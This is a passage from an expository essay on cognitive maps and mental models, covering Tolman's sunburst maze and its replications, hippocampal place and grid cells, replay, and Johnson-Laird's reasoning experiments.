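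If the rats had chosen at random, four or five would have taken each path. Instead, nineteen took path 6 and nine took path 1. Path 1 pointed towards the side of the room where the food had been, but Tolman and colleagues suspected that so many rats chose it only because it was the last path on that side. Tolman concluded in 1948 that the rats had acquired a comprehensive map that included the direction of the food in the room.

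By the strict definition, however, 34 of the 53 rats did not expect food at the right place, and the other 19 include any that took path 6 by luck. The experimenters thought a few more days of training would have taught the 34 to expect it there. The successful rats all went round the table and tried the beginnings of several paths before choosing. None chose in less than 85 seconds, and the average was nearly three and a half minutes.

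The scoring may also have favoured path 6. Eight rats first chose one of the short paths on the left, but the experimenters ignored these choices and counted a later one instead. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, object that the short paths led away from the food, so ignoring these choices biased the remaining ones towards it.

A second experiment, by Ritchie alone, gave a weaker result. He trained 50 rats to find food at one end or the other of a T, then turned the start and the table 180 degrees, so that the rats entered from the opposite side of the room. Of the 42 that chose a path, most didn't head for the food's exact position, but 24 took the outermost path on the correct side of the room. Tolman concluded only that these maps were "not altogether strip-like and narrow".

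### The lamp behind the food

Tolman and colleagues anticipated the objection that the rats in the sunburst maze had simply run towards the lamp. They argued that during training the rats had faced the lamp head-on as they ran to the food, whereas on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. If the rats had been looking for something like the old view, paths 5 and 7, with angles of 40 and 60 degrees, should have been nearly as attractive, but only five rats took either of them. The experimenters agreed that a rat needs some landmark to know where it is, and thought the lamp had served as one.

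But the lack of choices beside path 6 is also hard to explain with a map. A rat that estimates a direction from remembered turns and distances will make errors, and an error of ten degrees puts it on a neighbouring path. The rats' choices should therefore cluster around path 6. According to Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (2022), Gentry, Brown and Kaplan raised this point in 1947. Kim adds that the rats either had an astonishing ability to tell apart identical-looking paths or chose path 6 by chance.

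Chance seems unlikely to explain the result if each rat chose independently, because 19 choices of one path is about seven standard deviations above the number expected with 12 equally attractive paths. Later rats may have followed the scent of earlier ones, since the experimenters turned the table between rats but not the paths. Other experimenters also left their paths in place, though, and their rats did not take the shortcut. The room may also have contained another, unreported cue. Within a year or so, Ritchie found that rats in a different maze in Tolman's laboratory were orienting towards their home cages in the same room. Duvelle and Grieves consider both possibilities and can't confirm either.

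### Eighty years of replications

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the apparatus and the training, except that they made all 18 paths the same length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 percent took path 9 or 10, next to the blocked alley. They then tested the suggestion that more training would help, but after nine additional runs, 30 percent of the rats took path 9 or 10 and still none took path 6.

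In a follow-up the next year, Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats on a maze with eight choice points until the rats had clearly learned the route, averaging 0.35 errors a run. When the experimenters blocked that route and offered ten new paths, 5 percent of the rats took the one that led straight to the food. Slightly more than half took a path close to the blocked one, although it led away from both the food and the lamp.

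Duvelle and Grieves collected every published study of the sunburst maze they could find, 13 including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. For each experiment they asked which kind of path the subjects chose most often, and whether they chose it more often than chance. Subjects preferred the shortcut in 17 percent of the experiments and a path next to the blocked one in 32 percent. They had no clear preference in 26 percent. In the rest, they preferred an outermost path (6 percent), a path apparently determined by a visual cue (6 percent) or a path with no notable feature (13 percent). The reviewers counted ties between the shortcut and another kind of path as wins for the shortcut, so the 17 percent figure if anything overstates the support for Tolman. After the original study, four blind rats were the next group to prefer the shortcut, in 1967.

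These experiments also weaken the objection about the lamp. Several experimenters moved the lamp before the test or put it on the far side of the room, and their rats mostly ignored it. Only human subjects chose paths towards a light more often than chance. Birch and Korn's results are less clear. When they gave their rats 20 more runs and moved the lamp to the left, every final choice was for a path on the left. Kim takes this as a sign that the light had gained influence with training. Still, most rats don't seem to treat the lamp as a beacon. The original experimenters never separated the lamp from the food, so we can't tell whether their rats were heading for the lamp.

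Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, found that people do use the light. In a virtual copy of the maze, 60 volunteers walked the training route seven times to find a packet of crisps and then faced the 18 new paths. When a light stayed above the goal, 20 percent chose path 6, making it the most common choice. With even lighting and no lamp, 5 percent chose path 6, and 35 percent chose path 9 or 10. When the experimenters moved the light to the opposite side for the test, most people neither followed it nor took the shortcut.

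Afterwards, Wilson and Wilson asked the volunteers to point to the goal from the middle of the training maze and to draw a plan of it. All three groups pointed about equally well, with average errors of around 30 degrees, and most people drew fairly accurate plans. But people who drew better plans were no more likely to have chosen a good path. Wilson and Wilson suspect that the volunteers worked out the plan only when asked for it. Similarly, a successful probe of a neural network may recover information that the network itself doesn't use.

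David Olton suggested in 1979 that rats may be quite rational to prefer the paths next to the blocked one, because a rat that knows only a roundabout route should try to rejoin it beyond the obstacle. If so, rats should prefer whichever neighbouring path is more likely to cross the old route. Duvelle and Grieves looked for such a preference across all the experiments and found none. They think many of the animals were just repeating the response they had practised, in the nearest form available, which is what the stimulus-response school would have predicted.

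The test may partly explain the failures. A shortcut counts as evidence of a map only if it is new, but new surroundings make rats explore or frighten them. In the sunburst maze, 18 unfamiliar paths replace the familiar path and the food box, so even a rat with an excellent map might well stop looking for food. On the ring line, only one link closed, and the driver knew this and still wanted to reach South. A failed detour is good evidence against a comprehensive map only if the subject still wants to reach the old goal and believes it is in the same place.

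Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation, though they think other behavioural and neural evidence supports cognitive maps. The sunburst result was Tolman's most striking evidence for *comprehensive* maps, and it has not held up. His findings on latent learning, hesitation and hypotheses did not show how wide the rats' maps were.

### What Tolman meant by a map

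Behaviourists such as Tolman and Hull used "intervening variables", quantities that a theorist inserts between stimulus and response to improve predictions, without claiming that anything in the animal corresponds to them. Delmore argues that Tolman's cognitive map was one of these variables. The usual account is that Tolman broke with behaviourism in 1948 and became one of the first psychologists to explain behaviour by representations in the head. Delmore considers this a misreading by people who already know how psychology later developed.

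Much of his evidence comes from Tolman's work after 1948. Tolman published about a dozen more articles and a final treatise, and scarcely mentioned maps in any of them. In 1959 he still described beliefs, expectancies and representations as "merely an aid to thinking". He did publish a diagram labelled "Cognitive Map" in 1949, but it is unrelated to mazes. It shows a person whose access to sex is blocked by punishment, and who turns the resulting aggression on an outgroup to win social approval.

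Delmore also places the 1948 paper in an older dispute about whether psychology has its own subject matter or reduces to the physiology of nerves. William James had written of a "middle department" of the mind that transforms impressions before they lead to action, and his followers at Harvard taught Tolman. The opposing view passed from Alexander Bain, who compared the brain to a system of telegraph wires, through John B. Watson to Hull. On this reading, the contrast between control room and switchboard continued a nineteenth-century argument, with behaviourists on both sides.

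Tolman's contemporaries didn't find a clear theory of representation in the paper either. MacCorquodale and Meehl, who reviewed his work in 1954, granted that his experiments posed problems for the stimulus-response school. But they thought his maps were closer to metaphors than to psychological descriptions and covered gaps in his theory. They also worried that readers would assume the maps had the properties of ordinary ones.

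At the end of his 1948 paper, Tolman attributes childish behaviour in adults, racial hatred and hostility between nations to narrow cognitive maps, and recommends broad ones as a cure. The "paths" on these maps are ways of getting what one wants, and have no length or direction. In *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, published on Mapping as Process, a historian of cartography complains that Tolman slides from finding one's way around a place to having a moral outlook on the world, and warns against taking the metaphor literally.

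However, Tolman's text doesn't support Delmore's conclusion that the maps are not in the head and do not represent the geographical environment. Tolman writes that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain", and that it indicates routes, paths and relationships in the environment. Delmore answers that "field map" was Tolman's established term for a diagram of the forces acting on a subject. This may explain the phrase, but it doesn't explain why Tolman places the map in the rat's brain. Delmore also considers the lamp a much more obvious explanation of the sunburst result, but that objection is relevant only to whether Tolman was right, not to what he meant.

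The two readings conflict less if we separate what a theory describes from how firmly its author believes in it. Tolman described a structure in the brain that represents places and guides action, but he may have regarded the whole description as a useful way to predict what rats will do. The text supports calling him an early representationalist in the sense that his theory describes representations. It gives little support to the story that he broke with behaviourism, and it leaves out most of what a theory of such maps would need. Tolman doesn't say whether a map contains distances and angles or only a network of paths, or how a rat uses a map to make a decision, whereas Craik had at least sketched a mechanism.

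When John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel revived the term "cognitive map" in the 1970s, they considered Tolman's maps good metaphors but proposed that their own existed in the brain.

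## Map-like activity in the brain, 1971 to 2026

O'Keefe and Nadel could place their map in the brain because O'Keefe had recorded single neurons in moving rats. He and Jonathan Dostrovsky published the first results in 1971. They put fine wires into the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, and recorded spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons produce when they fire. Of the 76 cells, eight fired only or mainly when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing a particular way. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space, though they called their evidence preliminary.

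### Place cells

Researchers now call such a neuron a place cell. Its place field is the area where it fires. Johnson (2008), in a thesis that reviews the later recordings, reports that place fields cover all of a rat's surroundings and can stay in the same location for months. The fields rotate with distant landmarks but often persist when an experimenter removes them.

The spatial structure lies in which hippocampal cells fire together. Cells with overlapping fields fire at the same time when the rat is in the overlap, and cells with distant fields don't. Nearby places therefore produce similar patterns of activity, and the pattern changes gradually as the rat walks. The cells aren't physically arranged like a map of the room, since neighbouring cells don't have neighbouring fields.

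Researchers can work backwards from the pattern to the place. They first measure how often each cell fires at each position *x*. Given the activity *s* of all the cells over a short period, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position:

$$p(x \mid s) \propto p(x)\prod_i p(s_i \mid x)$$

Suppose that a rat is equally likely to be at A or B. In a given period, one cell fires with probability 0.8 at A and 0.1 at B, and a second fires with probability 0.3 at A and 0.6 at B. If only the first cell fires, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so the probability that the rat is at A is 0.56 / 0.60, or about 93 percent. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently once the position is fixed, which Johnson notes is controversial. This decoder is a kind of probe, so it can't show that the rat uses the position information.

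A place cell that fires at one spot in a room may fire somewhere unrelated in another room, or not at all, so the map φ from places to brain states differs from room to room. Some cells also respond to the route. When a rat alternates between the left and right arms of a maze, certain cells fire on the shared stem only when the rat is heading to one particular side. Craik's principle of unique determination gives a reason for this, since the same spot on the stem leads to different places on different runs. Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, report that hippocampal neurons in mice also distinguish overlapping routes that the animals chose themselves while looking for water.

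In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), O'Keefe and Nadel made a more definite claim than Tolman had. They proposed that the hippocampus holds a single map in which all distances and directions are consistent with one another, as on a survey map, and that other parts of the brain handle learning fixed routes and approaching landmarks. But place cells alone are weak evidence for distances. The order in which they fire shows which places are next to each other, and would be the same if every corridor were twice as long.

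### Grid cells

Better evidence that the brain represents distances came from the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, described neurons there, called grid cells, that each fired at many places as a rat foraged in a large enclosure. These places formed a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The distance between neighbouring firing places ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres, depending on the cell. Cells close together in the brain had lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other. The lattice turned when the experimenters turned a landmark, but it persisted in darkness, so the cells must also track the rat's own movements.

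A group of grid cells with the same spacing works like the dial on the ring line. On a straight track, the activity of a group with a spacing of 40 centimetres gives the rat's position within a 40-centimetre cycle. A step of 15 centimetres advances the activity by 15 centimetres within that cycle, wherever the rat starts. This satisfies φ(T(w, a)) = T′(φ(w), a), with the step as the action *a*. Like the dial, though, the group repeats its states, so its activity is the same at 10, 50, 90, 130 and 170 centimetres along the track. A second group with a spacing of 50 centimetres has five different states at those points (10, 0, 40, 30 and 20), so the two groups together identify every position on a two-metre track. Because equal steps produce equal changes everywhere, the code preserves distance as well as the order of places.

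### Running ahead at the choice point

Tolman could see his rats hesitate at a junction but could not tell whether they were foreseeing anything. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, decoded the activity of place cells during such pauses. One of their mazes had four T-junctions in a row, with food on the same side all day, and a rat that took a wrong turn at the last junction had to travel more than three metres. The other had a single junction, where a low tone meant food on the left and a high tone food on the right. Johnson and Redish recorded between 33 and 72 cells at a time in three rats, over four sessions.

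While a rat ran, the decoded position stayed close to the rat's real position. When the rat paused at the junction, the decoded position swept ahead of it, first down one arm and then the other. Each sweep lasted about 0.15 seconds, and sweeps took up 9 percent of the time at the junction. The decoded position hardly ever went down both arms at once, and it sometimes went left while the rat was moving right. In the maze where the food stayed on one side, the sweeps covered both arms on the early laps, then mostly the rewarded arm, and later faded. In the tone task, where each lap required a new decision, the sweeps continued throughout.

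These sweeps are the simulation that Tolman's observations lacked, and they declined with practice, as we would expect if deliberation gives way to habit. They are weaker evidence that the rats compared their options, because the sessions averaged 0.7 sweeps per lap and comparing options this way takes at least two. Many sweeps also stopped short of the food. Johnson replies that recordings from a few dozen cells may miss part of a sweep, and that a rat could judge an arm from a point on the way to the food if it had learned that point's value. He adds that the critical test is what other brain areas do with the sweeps.

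Later work made the alternation look more regular. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that switched between two upcoming paths eight times a second, in step with theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus of moving rats. That fits a brain that constantly reviews its options, but Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found that sweeps alternate between left and right even in open space with no fork. The sweeps also reached places the rats could never enter, and they continued during REM sleep. Alternation at a junction may therefore be part of general scanning that would happen anyway, though a rat might use it to make a choice.

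### Paths to a remembered goal

Hippocampal activity also represents places other than the rat's present position during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast activity that occur mostly in rest and sleep. Place cells that fired in order along a path fire again in a sequence lasting about a tenth of a second, which is called replay. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found that some of these sequences instead represent a path the rat is about to take.

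Pfeiffer and Foster's arena was two metres square, with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. On each trial, a rat first searched for chocolate in an unpredictable well, then returned to a "home" well where it always found chocolate. The home well changed every day, and the unpredictable well was different on each of the first 19 trials, so each of those journeys home had a new combination of start and goal. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 103 to 250 place cells simultaneously in each of four rats, and found 2,028 sequences of activity that traced smooth paths of 40 to 199 centimetres.

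Sequences that began away from the home well ended at it more often than at any other well. They matched the path the rat took next better than the path it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. They also didn't simply point where the rat was facing. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences followed that path and represented home less strongly.

A list of past journeys could not produce these sequences without a rule for joining its parts. But even when a sequence correctly predicts the rat's path, that doesn't show that the sequence guided the rat. Another part of the brain might choose the route, and the hippocampus might merely reflect that choice. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation interrupted ripples in waking rats and impaired their working memory but not their memory for fixed facts about the task. These experiments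 show that ripples matter for working memory, but the stimulation interrupted every ripple regardless of the path it depicted, so they don't show whether the depicted path guides the rat.

A new route also does not prove that the hippocampus planned it. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports new routes taken without a functioning hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster's task is harder to solve this way because its goal moves.

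### Planning or memory upkeep?

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) tested whether replay predicts a choice. Their maze had eight arms, one of which provided a large reward. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. After 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

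The four rats were neither more nor less likely to enter an arm next after replaying it. They disproportionately replayed arms where they had found reward in the past, even after the reward had stopped, and places they had not visited lately. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories that might otherwise fade. They point out that earlier studies supporting a role in planning, including Pfeiffer and Foster's, didn't offer the distant or outdated options that would have revealed this pattern. In a maze with a shock arm, replay also took place mostly at the reward site between trials, according to *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023). One rat did replay the shock arm and then the safe arm, which looks like deliberation, but this happened on trials where it had no choice.

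I don't think these results contradict Pfeiffer and Foster's. A well-trained rat in the eight-arm maze has to remember which arm holds the reward but already knows the way down every arm, whereas a rat in the open arena needs a new route each time. Loren Frank, one of Gillespie's co-authors, told Lyon (2021) that his group saw no effect of replay on the very next choice. He did not rule out a role in planning, since replay may update a map that the rat uses later. The eight-arm result is also not direct evidence about the sweeps at junctions, which accompany theta rather than ripples.

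In people, replay seems to support planning and preserve memories at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no choice was imminent, they found more replay of paths that people had visited less in the recent past.

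Pfeiffer and Foster's arena had no walls inside it, so their experiment could not show whether the sequences would go round an obstacle. Widloski and Foster (2022) put barriers in an arena and moved them, which was in effect a detour test for replay. The sequences went round the barriers in their new positions, although the place fields remained largely the same. As with the peg in the dial, the places keep their labels while the permitted transitions change.

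A replayed path can be new and physically possible without being a plan. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, describe a partly random mechanism that is more likely to replay frequent experiences and ones similar to the last one replayed, and that avoids immediate repeats. Such replay can join experiences into sequences that never happened, without a goal or any comparison of outcomes.

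### From places to relations

O'Keefe and Nadel's map was of space, while Tolman's had also covered what leads to what. Johnson thinks the sweeps fit Tolman's broader idea better. He describes an experiment by Tse and colleagues (2007) in which rats learned that each of six odours meant food in a particular place. Once they knew this arrangement, they learned two new odour-place pairs almost immediately. In another room, where the first six pairings kept changing, they failed to learn the same two. Something about the stable arrangement helped them learn new pairs.

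Behrens, Muller and colleagues (2018), in *What Is a Cognitive Map?*, argue that the system of place and grid cells organises knowledge in general. In one of their examples, people learned to morph a picture of a bird by changing the length of its neck and legs. Each bird is a point in a two-dimensional space, and changing its shape is a movement in some direction. Brain scans showed a signal that rose and fell six times as this direction turned through a full circle, which is the pattern grid cells would produce. But a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so the signal is only indirect evidence of grid cells.

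Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, looked for map-like structure in stories. They asked 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella or describe a daily routine, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. "Cinderella wears rags" lies close to "Cinderella wears a ballgown" in that space, although the two belong to different parts of the story, so the researchers trained a decoder to place each sentence in a new space based on eight events of the plot. People paused longer between sentences that were far apart in the new space, which is independent evidence that it captures something about how people organise a story. However, the researchers chose the events themselves and recorded no brain activity.

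### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) built a neural network to show how one system could handle both spatial and non-spatial relations. They named it after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who had argued that the hippocampus stores relations among memories of all kinds. The network moves through many environments that have the same layout but contain different items. At each step it receives the action just taken and has to predict the next item.

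One set of units holds an abstract position *g*, which plays the part of the entorhinal cortex. Each action *a* has its own weights, and these alone carry the position forward:

$$g_t = f(W_a\, g_{t-1})$$

The items do not appear in this equation, so the weights can only learn what holds in every environment, such as that a step north and a step south cancel out. Another set of units represents the item *x* now in view. A third set, which stands for the hippocampus, combines *g* and *x* into a pattern for "this item at this position". A fast memory strengthens the connections between units that are active together in that pattern. To predict the next item, the network updates *g* for the new action, uses it as a cue to retrieve the rest of the pattern from memory, and reads off the item. Training adjusts the weights *W* slowly over many environments, whereas the memory starts empty in each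 one.

Suppose the network has learned many ring lines with four stations and is then given a new one, with stations called Oak, Elm, Ash and Fir. It travels clockwise from Oak to Fir and stores each name with its position. It has learned from the earlier lines that four clockwise stops lead back to the start. It can therefore predict that the next stop after Fir is Oak, and that one stop anticlockwise from Oak is Fir, although it has never used the link between them.

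Whittington and colleagues found this kind of inference in larger layouts and in family trees, where the actions are relations such as "parent" and "sibling". In two-dimensional layouts, some position units developed repeating fields like those of grid cells. The combined units resembled place cells and changed their fields in each new environment.

The resemblance is weaker evidence for the theory because the designers built in the separation of position from items rather than having the network learn it. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) found that other networks trained to track position develop grid-like units only under particular design choices. The network predicts the results of actions it is given but cannot choose among them, though it could serve as a small-scale model for an animal that does choose.

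### A map, or a graph with labels?

The network learned in perfectly regular layouts, but human knowledge of places may not be so regular. On O'Keefe and Nadel's kind of map, the displacements round any closed route must add up to zero. A graph is looser. It stores places and the links between them, and may label each link with a rough length and each junction with an angle, but these labels need not be consistent with one another. For example, a graph can store a square walk that returns to its start even if three sides are labelled as ten metres long and the fourth as five, which no flat map can do.

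In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes" that carried them to another part of the maze and turned their surroundings by 90 degrees. None of the participants noticed. When they later had to walk straight to objects they had learned about, the wormholes shifted their shortcuts by about 40 degrees on average, close to the 45 the experimenters expected if people relied on the routes through the wormholes. A consistent map would not have produced this shift. Some neighbouring objects also swapped places in the directions people walked. Because links between places would not be enough for people to head in particular directions, Warren and colleagues concluded that the participants had stored a graph with approximate local labels.

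A defender of maps can answer that an impossible maze can only produce inconsistent knowledge, and doesn't show what people store about a possible one. I think this reply only partly succeeds, because a system that required consistency should have detected a problem, or at least represented the maze as the nearest consistent shape. Recordings from rats support both sides. Krupic and colleagues (2015) found that grid patterns become distorted in a trapezoidal enclosure, which makes them a poor measure of distance there. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) let rats explore two identical compartments joined by a corridor. At first the grid cells repeated the same pattern in both compartments, but with experience the patterns merged into a single continuous one. This suggests that local maps can merge into a consistent whole if the animal has enough time.

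Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021) propose that people form both maps and graphs, and rely on one or the other depending on the surroundings and the task. A graph without distances is enough to find every detour on the ring line, but not the shortcut in Tolman's sunburst maze. Finding such detours therefore doesn't show that an animal or a language model has a map, since it may have stored the routes as a graph.

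## Johnson-Laird's mental models and later theories of mental simulation, 1980 to 2026

In a 1980 paper and a 1983 book, *Mental Models*, the British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people can learn about a place from a description, without moving through it, by building a model of the situation in their heads. They can then use the model to draw conclusions that the description never states. *What are mental models?*, a page on a website about the theory, names Craik as the theory's forerunner in psychology, and Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein as its forerunners in philosophy.

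Craik had mostly discussed predicting physical events. Johnson-Laird wanted to explain deduction, in particular how people who have never studied logic get from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are.

### From sentences to models

According to Johnson-Laird (1985), a listener can represent what someone says at two levels. One representation stays close to the wording of the sentences, and the other is a mental model of the state of affairs they describe. He used mental models to explain how people make valid deductions without logic.

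Johnson-Laird's *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) makes three assumptions about these models. First, each model represents one possibility, or more exactly what a set of similar possibilities has in common. A model of a cup to the left of a plate, for example, need not specify how far apart they are. Second, models are as "iconic" (Peirce's term) as possible, meaning that their structure corresponds to the structure of what they represent. Third, the model of a description includes what is true in a possibility and leaves out what is false, which Johnson-Laird calls the principle of truth, because working memory is limited.

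A person reasons by building a model of the premises and looking in it for a relation that no premise states, which serves as a tentative conclusion. The person then searches for a counterexample, a possibility that fits the premises but not the conclusion. A conclusion that holds in every model is necessary, one that holds in most is probable, and one that holds in some is possible.

An experiment with two similar problems shows how people can fail to search for counterexamples. Some participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most of them concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers. Others read the same premises with "Italians" in place of "wine-drinkers", and very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen are Italians. Both arguments have the same invalid form. Johnson-Laird proposes that everyone first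 imagines a few French gourmets, some of whom are also wine-drinkers or Italians. People stop there if the tentative conclusion seems plausible, as it does with wine-drinkers, but Italian Frenchmen seem absurd, so people look for another arrangement and find one in which the Italian gourmets are different people from the French ones.

People also use counterexamples when nothing absurd prompts them. In another study, participants explained in writing why they rejected invalid conclusions. They gave a counterexample for 51 percent of the inferences when the conclusion was consistent with the premises but didn't follow from them. That fell to 21 percent when the conclusion contradicted the premises, because participants tended to point out the contradiction instead.

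Johnson-Laird therefore keeps Craik's requirement of shared structure, except that *What are mental models?* also allows symbols for negation, probability and believability. A cup's position in a mental layout can correspond to its position on a table, but nothing on the table corresponds to "not". The theory allows simulation but does not require it. Some models unfold in time to represent a series of events, while many of the reasoning experiments use descriptions of static situations.

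Johnson-Laird's theory requires the system to manipulate its model, since a person searching for a counterexample has to rearrange the model or build another. Unlike Craik's organism, which tries out several actions in one world, this person tries out different worlds that fit the same words.

### One layout or two

If people reason with models, problems that need more models should be harder. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested this in 1989 with descriptions of simple layouts. In one problem, with tableware substituted for the letters they used, the fork is to the right of the plate, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the cup is in front of the spoon, and the jug is in front of the fork. The question is how the cup and the jug are related.

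The first two premises give a row of spoon, plate and fork. The cup goes in front of the spoon and the jug in front of the fork, so the cup is to the left of the jug. No other layout fits the premises, so there is no counterexample.

A second problem changes two premises. The plate is now to the right of the fork, and the jug is in front of the plate. The spoon is still to the left of the plate, and the cup is still in front of the spoon. The fork and the spoon are therefore both to the left of the plate, but the premises don't determine which is further left.

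| Problem | Back row, left to right | Position of the cup | Position of the jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Spoon, plate, fork | In front of the spoon | In front of the fork |
| Two models, first layout | Spoon, fork, plate | In front of the spoon | In front of the plate |
| Two models, second layout | Fork, spoon, plate | In front of the spoon | In front of the plate |

The cup is to the left of the jug in all three layouts, so both problems have the same answer. But in the second problem, a careful reasoner has to check two layouts. Van der Henst (2002), in *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, reports that participants in one of Byrne and Johnson-Laird's experiments answered 70 percent of the one-model problems correctly and 46 percent of the two-model problems. Other researchers replicated the finding with temporal relations and with abstract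 ones.

Byrne and Johnson-Laird thought this result refuted mental logic, the theory that Lance Rips, Martin Braine and others defended. In that theory, people extract the logical form of the premises and apply rules of inference to it. One rule might be that if *x* is left of *y* and *y* is left of *z*, then *x* is left of *z*. Problems that require more rules, or more difficult ones, should be harder. In the one-model problem, no premise relates the spoon to the fork, so the reasoner has to derive that relation first. In the two-model problem, a premise already places the spoon to the left of the plate, and the reasoner can ignore the fork. Mental logic therefore seems to predict that the one-model problem is harder, but the participants found it easier.

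Van der Henst objects that people can't know in advance that the fork is irrelevant. Suppose a rule-user works out every relation that the premises leave unstated. Five objects make ten pairs, and the premises give four of the relations, so six remain. In the one-model problem, all six have a definite answer. In the two-model problem, two of them are "either left or right", because the fork could be on either side of the spoon and on either side of the cup. Storing both possibilities takes more memory, so mental logic can also predict that the second problem is harder. Conversely, a model-builder who knew that the fork was irrelevant would leave it out and need only one layout. The difference between 70 and 46 percent therefore shows that uncertainty makes reasoning harder, but not whether people reason with models or with rules.

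The same reply weakens another result that favours Johnson-Laird's theory. He reports that a one-model problem gets no easier when a change to the last premise shortens the shortest proof. But a person who works out every relation must find six definite ones in either version, so the shorter proof does not help.

Van der Henst finds it more promising to study the form in which people hold the premises. He cites a 1997 study in which Vandierendonck and De Vooght gave participants a second task while they read the premises. A task that occupied visual and spatial memory slowed their reading, but one that occupied verbal memory did not. We would expect this if people turn the sentences into layouts. *Spatial reasoning*, a page by supporters of the model theory, also claims support from a study by Cortes and colleagues (2022) on the transfer of spatial education to verbal reasoning in high-school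 students in Virginia.

A mental model's layout differs from a mental picture. Johnson-Laird reports that people reason most slowly about relations that are easy to picture, such as "dirtier than". They are faster with spatial relations such as "in front of" and abstract ones such as "smarter than". The easily pictured relations also produced extra activity in the visual part of the brain. He concludes that irrelevant visual detail gets in the way of reasoning. A mental model may therefore work better without a record of what things look like.

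### An ace that cannot be there

A theory that predicts specific mistakes is easier to test than one that predicts difficulty. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues wrote a computer program that followed the principle of truth, and it gave wrong answers to certain problems. They then found that people gave the same wrong answers.

In one of these problems, exactly one of three statements about a hand of cards is true:

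- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, 95 percent of participants said yes when asked whether the hand could contain an ace. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make the first two statements both true, and only one statement can be true.

The principle of truth explains the mistake. To imagine that the first statement is true, a person builds one model with a king, one with an ace and one with both. Two of the three contain an ace, so an ace seems possible. These models leave out the fact that the other two statements must then be false. Including that fact gives the following possibilities for the named cards.

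| The true statement | Cards that the false statements rule out | What the hand can contain |
|---|---|---|
| King or ace | Queen, ace, jack, ten | King |
| Queen or ace | King, ace, jack, ten | Queen |
| Jack or ten | King, queen, ace | Jack, ten, or both |

The ace no longer appears in any row. In the first row, for example, the second statement is false, so the hand has neither a queen nor an ace, and only a king can make the first statement true.

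Participants answered 15 percent of a set of such illusions correctly, compared with 91 percent of control problems, which people can get right even if they ignore what is false. People also err by answering no, so the mistake is not just a habit of answering yes. Suppose that only one of two statements is true: you have the bread, or you have exactly one of the soup and the salad. If you have the bread, could you also have both the soup and the salad? Most people say no. The correct answer is yes, because having the bread makes the second statement false, and it is false if you have both.

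These illusions are stronger evidence against mental logic than the spatial problems are. Someone who correctly applies valid rules to correctly understood premises won't conclude that the ace is possible. A defender can add a faulty rule or suppose that people misread the premises, but mental logic doesn't predict these particular mistakes. The model theory predicted them from an assumption about memory.

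People's errors in the card problem also show a weakness of models that preserve only part of their target's structure. Craik had accepted that a model need only resemble its target in the aspects under consideration, but here people leave out an aspect they need and are confident in the result.

### Deduction or probability?

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater question the assumption, shared by mental logic and the model theory, that people in these experiments are trying to make deductions. Because everyday premises are rarely certain, they argue that people judge how probable a conclusion is, given what they have learned.

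Someone who is told "If the bus is late, Ann takes a taxi" and learns that the bus is late might infer that Ann takes a taxi. Someone who learns instead that she didn't take a taxi might infer that the bus was on time. Both inferences are logically valid if the premises are certain, but people accept the first kind more readily. The model theory explains this by the extra possibilities that people must consider for the second inference. A probabilistic theory explains it by the difference in probability between the two conclusions. For example, if the bus is late on half of all days, and Ann takes a taxi on 90 percent of those days and on 80 percent of days overall, the first conclusion has a probability of 90 percent. She goes without a taxi on 20 percent of days. The bus is late on 5 percent of all days and on time on 15 percent when she does so, which gives the second conclusion a probability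 of 15/20, or 75 percent.

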